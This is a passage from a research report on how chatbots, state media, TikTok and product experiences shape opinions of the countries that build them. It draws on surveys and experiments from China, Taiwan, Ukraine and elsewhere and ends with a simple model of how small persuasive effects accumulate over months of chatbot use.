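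The two experiments may also conflict less than they seem to. If the Chinese label had been as effective as the strongest warning, it would have cut the 10.4-point shift by 28 percent, or 2.9 points. That is within the equivalence test's bounds of roughly 5 points, so the smaller experiment could easily have missed it. The results are consistent with the label having no effect or providing modest protection.

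Even the strongest warning left more than two-thirds of the persuasion intact. It also made people harder to correct, because ChatGPT was defending the view most economists hold. Similarly, a user who distrusts DeepSeek might reject both its slanted answer about Taiwan and its accurate correction of a false story about China. Neither experiment tested a warning that a chatbot favors its home government.

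A bare label may matter more when the user has little else to judge by. In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, Chua and Han (2026) showed 139 people in Singapore false health stories on social media, then showed one again with a note that a "U.S.-based" or "China-based" AI model had marked it as fake. Belief in the story fell overall from 4.3 to 1.5 on a five-point scale. The effects of the two labels differed significantly, by about 0.3 points, but Chua and Han don't state which country's checker worked better. Participants saw a verdict with no reasons, so the source was one of the few clues they had, whereas a user in a debate can judge the arguments directly. The sample was small and not representative, so this contrast is only suggestive.

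### Trust in foreign chatbots outside the United States

All this evidence on conversations comes from Americans, most of whom use American chatbots. Studies in China show that users can distrust a foreign chatbot on one subject and prefer it on another. *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, reports interviews with 20 regular users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen preferred Chinese tools, often because they wanted their data to stay in China or felt that a Chinese product was "ours." A teacher compared choosing ByteDance's Doubao to supporting the home team.

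Several of these users still turned to ChatGPT for politics. One graduate student normally used DeepSeek but complained about her university to ChatGPT, because the Chinese government wouldn't see what she wrote. A lawyer found ChatGPT more trustworthy on the government's shortcomings because it gave specific criticisms, while Chinese chatbots answered with set phrases. For these users, ChatGPT's foreign origin may make its account of China more persuasive. The researchers point out that an answer that feels more candid may just be closer to what the user prefers to hear.

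A larger survey found a pattern similar to the American one. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI. On a five-point scale, respondents rated DeepSeek's competence only slightly above ChatGPT's (3.58 to 3.50). The gap was wider for emotional trust, which includes being willing to share feelings and expecting support (3.44 to 3.18). This wider gap came mainly from people with high trust in their government's handling of AI, who rated DeepSeek 3.68 and ChatGPT 3.25. Those with low trust rated them 3.20 and 3.11.

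In both countries, people rated the domestic and foreign systems about equally competent but felt warmer toward the domestic one. The Chinese survey compared two real products, though, so some of the gap may come from how DeepSeek writes in Chinese. The survey also measured trust rather than persuasion, and the American experiment shows that lower trust in a foreign model doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive.

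In countries that built neither system, the effect of a label naming a chatbot's country of origin probably depends on what people already think of that country. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 37 percent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China. People with a favorable view of a country were more likely to trust it to do so. These figures measure trust in countries as regulators, but trust in their chatbots could well follow the same pattern. About three-quarters of Kenyans view China favorably, so the label "Chinese" may be more likely to reassure the student in Nairobi than to make them wary.

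Distrust of a foreign supplier doesn't always stop people from using its products. In a survey of 1,003 people for the German industry association Bitkom, 72 percent said Germany depends too much on the United States for AI, and 67 percent said they would like to use a German AI. Yet 71 percent of AI users used ChatGPT, 8 percent DeepSeek and 4 percent Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, according to Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026). This is partly because many users don't know the alternatives. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the slides for the survey, shows that 77 percent of AI users had never heard of Le Chat and 69 percent had never heard of DeepSeek.

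### When the user doesn't know which model is answering

A user can't discount a chatbot's answers for being foreign if she doesn't know that the chatbot is foreign. People often don't know where ordinary technology comes from. *European consumers mistrust Chinese routers* (2026), a survey published by FRITZ!, a German router maker that competes with Chinese brands, found that only 14 percent of respondents knew that TP-Link devices come from China. Another 16 percent thought the company was European, and about half weren't sure. Yet 58 percent of the German respondents said they distrusted Chinese router makers, so some of them may well own a Chinese router without knowing it.

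The same can happen with chatbots built on another country's model. Users who don't know that SEA-LION v4 is built on a Chinese model will probably judge its answer about the South China Sea as coming from a Singaporean system. If the machine heuristic is right, they may not think about its nationality at all.

Knowing a model's origin can make a user look for the wrong slant. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia who asks ChatGPT about Xi Jinping may be on guard against American bias, although ChatGPT's answers in Chinese tend to be friendlier to Beijing. If he corrects for a pro-American slant, he may end up with an even friendlier view of Beijing than the one in the answer.

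## What foreign broadcasting and social media do to opinions of a country

None of the chatbot experiments described so far measured how people felt about the country that built the chatbot. Researchers studying state broadcasters, TikTok videos and diplomats' posts have asked that question or a similar one. Their results are the closest evidence on how much a foreign source can change opinions of its own country, though a chatbot differs from a television channel in several ways.

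### Two videos in 19 countries

The experiment that covers the most countries is *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the “China Model” is Superior* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2025). In 2022, the researchers showed short videos to 6,276 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India, Mexico and Spain, but not China or the United States. The videos were real ones that the Chinese and US governments' media had produced for foreign audiences.

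In The Diplomat's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), a member of the team described the videos. The Chinese videos emphasized results, such as falling poverty, new infrastructure and a legislature that responds to popular demands. They clearly named their source and were factually accurate but slanted. The American videos praised civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship.

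The researchers randomly assigned people to watch two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature videos. The nature group, which saw neither government's message, served as the control. Everyone then compared the two countries' political and economic models.

| Videos watched | Preferred China's political model | Preferred China's economic model |
|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
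| Two Chinese videos | 54% | 58% |
| One Chinese, one American | 32% | 40% |

The rise from 16 to 54 percent, which Mattingly and colleagues highlighted in their 2023 preprint, could reflect small changes in individual opinions. In the journal version, they describe the average respondent as moving from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. According to Domino Theory, people answered on a six-point scale, which presumably had no neutral option, so someone who moved one step across the middle would count as having switched sides.

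By a rough measure, the American and Chinese videos were about equally persuasive among people who didn't already prefer the political model being promoted. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco 2023) reports that the American videos raised preference for the American model by only 8 percentage points. But if 84 percent of people already preferred that model, only 16 percent were left to win over, and the videos won over about half of them. The Chinese videos raised preference for China's model by 38 of a possible 84 points, or about 45 percent. However, the people who already preferred China's model may have differed from the rest in other ways.

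The group that saw one video of each kind moved toward China on average, but this doesn't show that the Chinese videos were more persuasive. Far more people started on the American side, so equally persuasive videos could have produced the same result. Starting opinions may also have changed since 2022. Pew's surveys show that opinion of China has risen and opinion of the United States has fallen in many countries, which would give American messages more room to change minds today.

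The Chinese videos had the most effect in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. Many participants knew little about China. In the nature group, 43 percent thought China had a democratic political system and 48 percent thought its citizens had a right to free speech, according to Mazzocco. Two short videos can add a lot to what such people know. Someone may prefer one country's model to another's without liking the country, so the percentages who preferred each model don't measure country favorability.

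### Why ordinary viewing probably does less

The researchers asked their questions right after the videos, when any effect is likely to be near its peak. The effects of persuasive conversations with chatbots shrank considerably within months, and there is little reason to expect the effects of two video clips to last longer. A video about economic growth also makes people think about growth just before they compare economic models. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were testing and answered accordingly.

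Outside an experiment, a viewer in Lagos or Mexico City will also see plenty of news that the Chinese government didn't produce. The shift toward China's political model was 38 points among people who watched two Chinese videos, and 16 points among those who watched one Chinese and one American video. Part of that difference must come from watching one fewer Chinese video, so the experiment doesn't isolate the American video's effect.

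The biggest difference is probably that people in ordinary life choose what to watch. Incerti and colleagues cite an experiment by Egami and others on CGTN, China's international television network, in which the people whom the channel persuaded most were the least likely to choose it. Those who do choose it already tend to like China, so it has less room to change their opinions.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that watching CGTN raises favorability by 10 points among the 90 percent of people who would never choose it and by 2 points among the 10 percent who would. An experiment that makes everyone watch finds an average effect of

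$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2 \text{ points}.$$

In ordinary life only the second group watches, so average opinion in the whole population rises by 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 points. The experiment would correctly measure how much the channel can change a viewer's opinion but greatly overstate how much it changes average opinion in the population.

Shen (2025), in *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, reports six survey experiments whose results contradict the common view that people resist a message more when someone forces it on them.

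### Four minutes of TikTok

In the experiment described earlier, Incerti and colleagues used a copy of TikTok to test both forced and free viewing. They assigned about a fifth of their American participants to a version that didn't allow skipping, while the rest could scroll past anything. The videos about China came from either state media or pro-China influencers, and participants who could skip saw them mixed with unrelated entertainment, as they would on TikTok.

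The researchers measured favorability on a four-point scale. The table shows the average difference from the control group, who saw only unrelated videos.

| Videos about China | No skipping | Free to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-China influencers | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Chinese state media | −0.09 (not statistically significant) | −0.09 |

A rise of 0.21 is equivalent to about one person in five moving up a step, for example from "somewhat unfavorable" to "somewhat favorable", and nobody else moving. On a scale from 0 to 100, it would be about 7 points. Influencers also improved opinions of China's economy, political system and culture, whether or not people could skip.

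Letting people skip videos didn't reduce the effect. This seems to contradict the argument about choice, but their choice was limited because the researchers had put the videos in the feed and required everyone to stay for four minutes. On the real TikTok, pro-China influencers appear in users' feeds relatively rarely. People watched 28 percent of the average influencer video, 27 percent of the average state media video and 20 percent of the average celebrity video, so few seem to have avoided the subject of China. The result suggests that people will watch such videos when an app offers them, but it doesn't show that they would look for a Chinese state channel.

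Chinese state media made Americans less favorable to China, though similar material had persuaded people in 19 other countries. The content of the videos probably explains part of the difference. Several of the most damaging state videos showed Chinese officials criticizing the United States or Chinese troops marching in Moscow, and Americans who watched state media reported more anger than the control group did. The most effective influencer videos showed electric cars, high-speed trains and modern cities. The source may matter too, because an influencer has no obvious tie to the government. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, since influencers and state media posted different videos.

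Influencers aren't always as independent as they look. In 2025, a Chinese state-run youth federation offered Americans with at least 300,000 followers an all-expenses-paid ten-day trip through China, according to Semafor. Their followers could take the sponsorship into account only if they knew about it.

Incerti and colleagues also invited participants to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen crackdown and condemned the Chinese government. Although opinions had shifted, neither influencers nor state media detectably changed how many people signed. The researchers didn't contact participants again later, so it is unknown how long the higher ratings lasted.

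### Friendly messages and attacks

In 2020, researchers tested the difference in content more directly by showing real tweets by Chinese diplomats to 4,677 Indians, most of them under 40. One group read tweets about Chinese friendship and aid, such as donations to the Indian Red Cross. A second group read tweets attacking the United States as a threat to world peace, and a control group read tweets about entertainment.

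The friendly tweets improved opinions of China's government by about a tenth of a standard deviation, close to the *d* of 0.12 in the earlier thermometer example. The attacks had no measurable effect on opinions of either China or the United States.

In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on the border, and at least 20 Indians died. The researchers had surveyed half the participants before the clash and surveyed the other half within days after it. The friendly tweets still improved opinions of China by about as much as before, but the tweets attacking America now lowered opinions of the Chinese people and raised opinions of Americans. The researchers hadn't planned to study a crisis, so this last result needs to be replicated.

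People in India had more reason to care whether China was generous to India than to care about China's quarrel with Washington. If the same holds for chatbots, a flattering account of a Chinese-built railway in Kenya would improve users' opinions of China more than an anti-American aside would. Audits that combine pro-Chinese and anti-American answers into one score would hide that difference. Likewise, an American chatbot's criticism of Beijing might not improve opinions of the United States among people who live in neither country.

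### Surveys of TikTok users

TikTok's Chinese ownership has led researchers to ask whether its regular users think better of China. For *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025), researchers from Rutgers University and the Network Contagion Research Institute opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posed as 16-year-old Americans, and searched for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen". TikTok showed them far less content critical of China than the other two platforms did. They then surveyed 1,214 Americans and found that TikTok users, especially heavy ones, had a more positive view of China's human rights record and of China as a place to visit.

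The think tank Doublethink Lab found a similar pattern in Taiwan in March 2025, Taiwan News reported. The lab compared people who used TikTok several times a week for more than half an hour, or several times a day for shorter periods, with people who used it much less.

| Opinion | Active users | Less active users |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is responsible for tensions with Taiwan | 38.9% | 51.8% |
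| Taiwan's own government is responsible | 35.0% | 29.4% |
| The United States is responsible | 15.5% | 10.2% |
| Unification would not change ordinary lives much | 45.2% | 33.2% |
| The US would not send help if China attacked (strongly agree) | 22.3% | 13.5% |

These gaps are what one would expect if TikTok made people friendlier to Beijing. But they could also appear if TikTok changed nobody's mind. Imagine 2,000 people in Taiwan, half of them relaxed about China and half wary of it before they ever open the app. Many of the wary ones avoid Chinese apps, so 800 of the relaxed people become active users but only 200 of the wary ones do. Suppose that 35 percent of relaxed people and 55 percent of wary people blame Beijing for the tensions, whatever apps they use. Then the shares who blame Beijing are

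$$\text{active users: } \frac{0.35 \times 800 + 0.55 \times 200}{1000} = 39\%$$

$$\text{other people: } \frac{0.35 \times 200 + 0.55 \times 800}{1000} = 51\%.$$

These invented numbers almost exactly reproduce the real gap, even though TikTok has no effect in the example. But the example requires very strong sorting, and selection may explain only part of the real gap. Age or political interest could explain more of it, if they affect both TikTok use and opinions of China.

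Comparing people who support the same party reduces this problem. Among supporters of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which is wary of Beijing, 23.9 percent of active TikTok users agreed that the party was no different from the Chinese Communist Party and that Taiwan lacked free speech, compared with 9.3 percent of less active users. Party loyalty alone can't explain the gaps. But lukewarm DPP supporters may be more likely both to use a Chinese-owned app and to criticize the party, so the comparison doesn't show that TikTok caused the criticism.

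The American study has the same weakness. Its search tests are evidence that TikTok shows people less criticism of China, and its survey shows that heavy users think better of China. But neither shows that the missing criticism caused the better opinion, because most people rarely search TikTok for "Xinjiang". Users who enjoy the app may also give China some of the credit, which would be a product-image effect.

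### Two weeks of news and years of television

Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, randomly assigned people in Taiwan to read news from the China Times in their daily lives for two weeks. The China Times is a Taiwanese media group whose owner has large business interests in mainland China. It covers Beijing favorably and has faced allegations of taking editorial instructions from Chinese officials.

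Before Taiwan's 2020 election, Kao gave half the participants a website with the group's political news, including 106 articles over the two weeks. A fifth got a similar site with the group's entertainment news, and the rest got no site. Kao excluded people who already followed the China Times. Daily emails reminded participants to visit, and those who averaged three minutes a day earned about five dollars.

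Being assigned political news improved participants' attitudes toward China by an average of 0.21 standard deviations on an eight-question index. They became warmer toward China in general, saw it as less of a threat and were keener on trade with it. Their opinion of Xi Jinping's role in world affairs didn't change. In the political-news group, 20.3 percent switched to Han Kuo-yu, Beijing's preferred candidate, compared with 8.7 percent in the entertainment group and 7.7 percent in the group with no site.

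The entertainment site carried the same brand and caused no such shift, so the political articles must have made the difference, which this report calls a content effect. The 0.21 is an average over everyone assigned to the political site, although only about half of the people assigned to either site ever opened it. Those who read more seemed to change more, but they chose how much to read, so the pattern could reflect their interest.

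The average combines opposite reactions. People without a party affiliation and those friendly to China moved toward Beijing's positions, while people skeptical of China showed signs of moving further away. The effect was also larger among people who paid little attention to politics.

More than half of the participants didn't complete the final survey. When Kao assumed that the political news had no effect on those who dropped out, the estimated effects shrank but didn't disappear. The final survey took place the day after the election, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes lasted. The experiment also took place during a campaign in which many voters were undecided, whereas most of a chatbot's users aren't about to vote on relations with China.

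Russian television in Ukraine provides evidence from much longer exposure. Russian broadcasts crossed the border, but hills and other terrain blocked the signal in some places, so one settlement could receive Russian channels clearly while its neighbor received nothing. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) used this difference as a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances divide people almost as randomly as a researcher would. This avoids much of the selection problem, because people didn't move house to get the signal.

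In Ukraine's 2014 elections, access to Russian television raised support for pro-Russian candidates and parties, apparently by changing people's minds rather than by bringing more pro-Russian voters to the polls. Voters who had supported such candidates before were the most likely to be swayed, while those who disliked Russia either didn't change or moved further away from it. The average effect favored Russia because the border region studied had long supported pro-Russian politicians. In a hostile region, the same broadcasts might have had no effect or hurt Russia. These findings are based on votes for Ukrainian politicians, however, and a voter could support one without feeling warmer toward Russia.

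In Tanzania, the Chinese company StarTimes brought digital television to some regions before others. People in the early regions became less likely to name China as the best model for development, though people who owned a television were more favorable toward China. StarTimes sells access to many channels, so its customers may have watched few programs about China.

The results from Taiwan and Ukraine suggest that users' existing opinions of a country affect whether a chatbot moves them toward it or away from it. About three-quarters of Kenyans view China favorably, so a chatbot that praises China would have a mostly receptive audience there. In a country where most people distrust China, the same answers might change the average opinion little but leave people more divided. The same reasoning applies to an American chatbot that praises the United States in a country where the US government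 has become unpopular.

### How a chatbot differs from these media

A chatbot resembles a broadcaster in some respects and a reference book in others. The table compares it with the media in these studies.

| Feature | Television and TikTok | Chatbot | Likely result for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | Viewers pick a channel, or an app picks the video | The user asks | More people exposed, and more attention per answer |
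| Whether the source is visible | State channels often have labels; influencers' sponsors may be hidden | Users may know the brand but not its country | Less backlash than state media |
| How much concerns the country | Most of the material tested | Very few answers | Much smaller total effect |
| Whether the user can question it | Hardly | Yes | Could strengthen or weaken the effect |

A student in Nairobi might open DeepSeek because she has an essay to write, and her feelings about China may have little to do with that choice. A Chinese chatbot can therefore reach people who would never watch CGTN, and the experiment by Egami and others suggests that Chinese content would persuade these people most. When she does ask about China, she wants the answer and will probably read it more closely than a video she happened to scroll past. But she picks the subject, so the developer can't make her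 ask about China.

A chatbot's answer also doesn't look like a government broadcast. This may make it more persuasive, since Americans reacted badly to Chinese state media but not to influencers. The advantage would be smaller where China is popular, because the videos in the 19-country experiment persuaded people despite their clear labels. Labels may also have little effect on social media. In an American experiment, Twitter-style tags on state media accounts didn't reduce belief in the accounts' false claims, apparently because people rarely noticed the tags.

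The small number of relevant answers most users read probably outweighs both advantages. Participants in the Taiwanese experiment had 106 political articles to read in two weeks. If the student asks DeepSeek one question about China a week, she will read two answers in that time, and one or both may be accurate and balanced. In the TikTok experiment, each extra minute of influencer videos raised favorability by about 0.1 on the four-point scale, so the amount people watch seems to matter. Chinese models that bring Beijing's rhetoric into answers about other countries would expose users to more of it, but users might find it as off-putting as Americans found state media.

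Users' ability to ask questions could strengthen or weaken a chatbot's influence on their opinions. Unlike a television program, a chatbot can respond to doubts, and conversations moved opinion further than written messages in the experiments described earlier. But a doubtful user can also ask what critics of the Chinese government say. An honest answer may undo the slant of the first reply, but a model trained to defend the official position will produce another argument for it. Asking mainly helps people who were already suspicious, because users who don't notice the slant have no reason to ask.

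A written answer also lacks the pictures that made the influencers' videos persuasive. Their most effective clips showed what Chinese industry could build, often with little or no political argument. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot may be users finding that it works well.

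## Whether a good chatbot improves its country's image

A product-image effect can occur even if users never ask about politics. Suppose DeepSeek helps the student in Nairobi understand a statistics problem for free. She decides that it is an excellent tool and its engineers must be very good. If she knows they are Chinese, she may conclude that China is strong in technology. She may then feel warmer toward China or its people, or think better of the government that presides over such progress.

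Her good opinion of the chatbot may not extend to China. She may credit AI in general, since ChatGPT can also do statistics homework, or credit DeepSeek as a company without thinking about China. She can also admire Chinese engineers while disliking their government, or think they succeeded despite it. The student in São Paulo may likewise credit OpenAI for ChatGPT without liking the United States any better.

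### Country images and products

Marketing researchers have studied the link between products and countries since 1965, when Schooler showed that people rate identical products differently depending on where they come from. *Advancing the country image construct* cites estimates that the field had produced well over 1,000 publications by 2006. Most of this research is about how a country's image affects opinions of its products, the reverse of the question here.

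In 1989, Han distinguished two accounts of the link between a country's image and opinions of its products. In the halo account, people who don't know a country's products judge them by what they think of the country. In the summary account, people who do know the products build their image of the country from that experience. A Kenyan who admires China may expect DeepSeek to be good before trying it, while another may come to admire China because they found DeepSeek good. In both cases, a survey would find that people who like DeepSeek also like China.

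The summary account is also narrower than it seems. Lopez and Balabanis (2021) point out in *The influence of a country's brands and industry on its image* that Han measured a country's image by asking about its products, such as Japanese television sets. A buyer who is happy with a Japanese television may think better of Japanese televisions without changing her mind about Japan.

A good experience with a product can also make people stop caring where it comes from. In *Removing Negative Country Images*, Tse and Lee found that a strong brand outweighed the poor reputation of the country where a product was assembled. Once people had tried the product, the origin of its parts no longer affected their judgment either. An American who expects little of a Chinese chatbot might try DeepSeek, find that it works and stop caring that it is Chinese. That wouldn't necessarily improve China's image.

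### Experiments that start with the product

Lopez and Balabanis tested whether a country's brands affect its image. They asked 115 British adults to name as many Italian brands as they could, rate each one and then rate Italy. The same people did this for South Korea. A second group of 112 people rated both countries without naming any brands. In another experiment, 116 people named products instead of brands, and the researchers compared them with the same 112 people.

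| What people rated | After naming brands | After naming products |
|---|---|---|
| The country's products | Higher | Higher |
| Its economy and technology | Higher | Higher |
| Its political system | No detectable effect | Higher |

The evidence on politics is therefore mixed. The political questions were about whether the country had a civilian government, a free market and democracy, so even a higher rating doesn't show that people approved of the government in power at the time.

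The effect was weaker for broader subjects. Naming brands improved the image of particular industries, such as Italian fashion or Korean electronics, by an average of *d* = 0.38. For the two countries, the average was *d* = 0.20, a small effect. The country average includes ratings of the countries' products, so the effect on opinions of the countries themselves may have been smaller.

In these experiments, Lopez and Balabanis reminded people of brands they already knew, without having them use a product, and asked them to rate the country minutes later. The results show that thinking about brands can influence people's opinion of a country, but not that months of using a product would change it. Lopez and Balabanis also didn't measure country favorability.

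In a 2012 experiment by White, described by Lopez and Balabanis, Americans watched a four-minute video revealing that the Skype software came from Estonia, IKEA from Sweden and Red Bull from Austria. Their opinions of all three countries improved, and their opinion of Estonia improved most. White compared ratings before and after the video, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice. Many Americans probably knew little about Estonia, so learning about Skype could change their opinion of it a lot. Most people have heard far more about China and the United States, so one more good product should affect their opinions of those countries less.

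### A first chat with GPT-3.5

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good feelings about a chatbot extend beyond that chatbot. The experiment involved 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience with such systems. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the others didn't.

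The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more likely to enjoy it. It also gave them a more critical and realistic idea of what the chatbot could do. But their feelings about AI in general changed little. They became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

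If enjoying a chatbot barely changes what people think of AI, it will probably do even less for their opinion of the country that built it. The chatbot is an example of AI, but its connection to a country matters only if the user knows and thinks about it. The industry and country ratings in the British experiments are consistent with this.

This is still an argument by analogy, because Schmidt and colleagues studied feelings about AI, not about the United States, where GPT-3.5 was built. A single chat is also much less exposure than a year of homework help, and a sample of 220 could miss a small effect. The reduced fear of medical AI suggests that feelings about a chatbot can spread to something concrete and closely related to it. Chinese technology may be related closely enough to DeepSeek for that to happen, even if the Chinese government isn't.

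### Opinion after DeepSeek's breakthrough

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Within a week, its app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and the chip maker Nvidia had lost about $590 billion in market value in one day, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Many people who never opened the app heard about it on the news, so China could have gained prestige even among people who don't use its chatbots. A comparison of users with non-users would miss that gain.

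Many people now see China as a leader in AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports on a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which found that China was overtaking the United States as the perceived AI superpower in much of the world. Just over half of Americans still put the United States ahead, as did majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam. But in a separate survey in June 2026, 33 percent of Americans weren't sure which of the two countries was more advanced, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

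Japan and India are also among the countries where people like China least. Only 11 percent of Japanese adults and 23 percent of Indians view it favorably (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026, *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*). This pattern could arise because respect for Chinese AI makes people like China, but the halo account explains it just as well, since people who dislike China may be reluctant to believe that its AI is ahead.

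People can also want a country's technology without trusting the country. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Artificial Analysis, 71 percent of American respondents and 87 percent of those in the European Union said they were willing to adopt Chinese language models. More than half, however, would use only models hosted outside China (Jiang, 2025, *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*). The survey covered users, not the general public. Among all American adults, only 27 percent viewed China favorably in 2026.

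Pew's surveys show a similar gap between liking China and approving of how it is governed.

| Adults who... | Spain | Italy | Singapore | Median of 37 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View China favorably | 54% | 51% | 73% | 51% |
| Have confidence in Xi Jinping on world affairs | 33% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Think China's government respects personal freedoms | 19% | 15% | 43% | 26% |

Even if DeepSeek has made Italians like China more, most of them still don't think its government respects freedoms. But admiration for a country can sometimes extend to its politics. The influencer videos that Incerti and colleagues tested were most persuasive when they showed China's advanced economy, but they also improved opinions of its political system.

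### Other reasons why China's image improved

Opinion of China has improved since R1 came out, but chatbots are only one possible cause. The table shows the median share of adults who view each country favorably, across 20 countries that Pew Research Center has surveyed every year since 2023.

| Country rated | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |

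China's rating barely moved between 2023 and 2024 and then rose in the first survey after R1's release. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump returned to office, so comparing opinions before and after that date can't separate the effects of the two events. The rise was larger in the second year, long after the first excitement about DeepSeek. That could reflect later Chinese models, but the United States also lost twice as much support that year as the year before.

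Approval of the two governments followed the same pattern. Gallup's *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (2026) reports that across more than 130 countries, median approval of American leadership fell from 39 percent in 2024 to 31 percent in 2025, while approval of China's leadership rose from 32 to 36 percent. Laura Silver of Pew suggested in infonews.ca's *Global views of China and Xi improve* that opinion of one superpower may shift when opinion of another does. If so, China could gain from anger at Washington even among people who have never heard of DeepSeek.

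Party differences within the United States also suggest a political cause. The rise in favorable views of China came largely from Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026). The share of Democrats with a favorable view rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 10 to 18 percent. A good chatbot should impress users of both parties, so its effect on China's image wouldn't by itself explain the larger rise among Democrats unless they used Chinese models more or were more willing to credit China for them.

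Part of the rise may be a recovery. China's image was near historic lows in many countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, Silver and colleagues note, and some of the largest recent gains came in places where it had fallen furthest, such as Australia, Canada and Sweden. Its image has also worsened in a few countries since then, with favorable views falling by 11 points in Thailand, by 5 in South Africa, and from 33 to 19 percent in a single year in Israel. People in those countries could also have heard about DeepSeek, so if it helped China's image there, other events outweighed it.

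A good chatbot could still improve its country's image by a point or two. Surveys that sample different people each year can't detect an effect that small among so many larger changes.

### When a chatbot embarrasses its country

A bad chatbot could harm its country's image by the same steps. Magnusson and colleagues, whose work Lopez and Balabanis review, told people about invented safety recalls of well-known German and South Korean cars. The recalls lowered people's opinion of the countries' products but didn't affect the general image of economically advanced countries. By contrast, Waseem (2019), in *Spill-over Characterization of Brand Transgression*, found that all four kinds of brand misconduct studied hurt both other brands from the same country and the country's image.

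Lopez and Balabanis caution that negative information usually changes attitudes more than positive information does. One leak of private conversations might therefore undo the goodwill from many useful answers. The country's share of the blame probably depends on the kind of failure. If Grok insulted a user in Brazil, he would most likely blame xAI or its owner, and perhaps American technology companies in general. If DeepSeek deletes an answer about Tiananmen in front of the student in Nairobi, she has good reason to blame the Chinese government, because Chinese law requires such censorship. She has less reason to credit that government when DeepSeek helps with her statistics homework.

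Users may also tolerate censorship without thinking less of China. ChinaFile found that censorship hadn't stopped people around the world from adopting Chinese models, but people can keep using a product while their opinion of the country that made it gets worse.

News coverage of a failure may affect who gets the blame. *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington’s tough approach* (2026) reports a survey experiment by the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans. Participants read an invented article about intellectual property theft that blamed either "China" or the "Chinese government." The Committee then asked how they viewed Chinese Americans and Chinese immigrants, and concluded that naming the government can reduce hostility toward people of Chinese descent. No version blamed a company, so the experiment doesn't show whether a headline about "DeepSeek's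 data leak" would harm China's image less than one about "China's data leak."

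## Whether small shifts add up over months of use

The student in Nairobi uses DeepSeek every day, but most of the experiments described so far tested a single conversation or a few minutes of video. If one answer about China moves her opinion by a fraction of a point, a year of answers could add up to a large change, or each shift could fade before the next. The total change depends on how often she asks about China, how much each answer moves her and how quickly the effect wears off.

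### A simple model

Suppose each relevant conversation raises her rating of China by *e* points on the thermometer from 0 to 100, compared with what her usual source would have done. She has *n* such conversations a week, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives each week. Every week then adds *n* × *e* points. Of the points she gained a week earlier, a share *r* remains, of those from two weeks earlier *r*², and so on. After *T* weeks the shift is

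$$n e\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{T-1}) = n e\,\frac{1 - r^T}{1 - r}.$$

If *e* = 0.3, *n* = 0.5 (one relevant conversation every two weeks) and *r* = 0.9, she gains 0.15 points in the first week. By the end of the second week, she has kept 0.135 of those points and gained another 0.15, for a total of 0.285. After 26 weeks the shift is about 1.4 points. It can't go above 1.5, because at that level she loses a tenth of the shift each week, which equals the 0.15 points she gains. Half a year of use therefore produces almost as large a shift as ten years would.

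These numbers are only illustrations. The 0.3 is lower than the earlier rough estimate of one point for a slanted answer because a general feeling about a country probably moves less than an opinion on a specific proposal. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Shift after 26 weeks | Highest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Each conversation moves her 0.6 points | 2.81 | 3.00 |
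| Two relevant conversations a week | 5.61 | 6.00 |
| One relevant conversation every ten weeks | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 80 percent survives each week | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 98 percent survives each week | 3.06 | 7.50 |

Doubling *e* or *n* doubles the shift. Retention matters most in the long run. If 98 percent of the shift lasts from one week to the next, the shift after half a year is only about twice as large as in the example, but the highest possible shift is five times as large, and she would need years to get near it.

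The total shift has an upper limit only because, in the formula, every gain eventually fades to zero. In the longest follow-up of a persuasive conversation, about 14 percent of the effect remained after five to ten months. If that remainder never faded, the student would permanently keep about 0.02 points of each week's gain, and the total would grow by roughly one point a year with no upper limit.

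### How often people ask about politics or other countries

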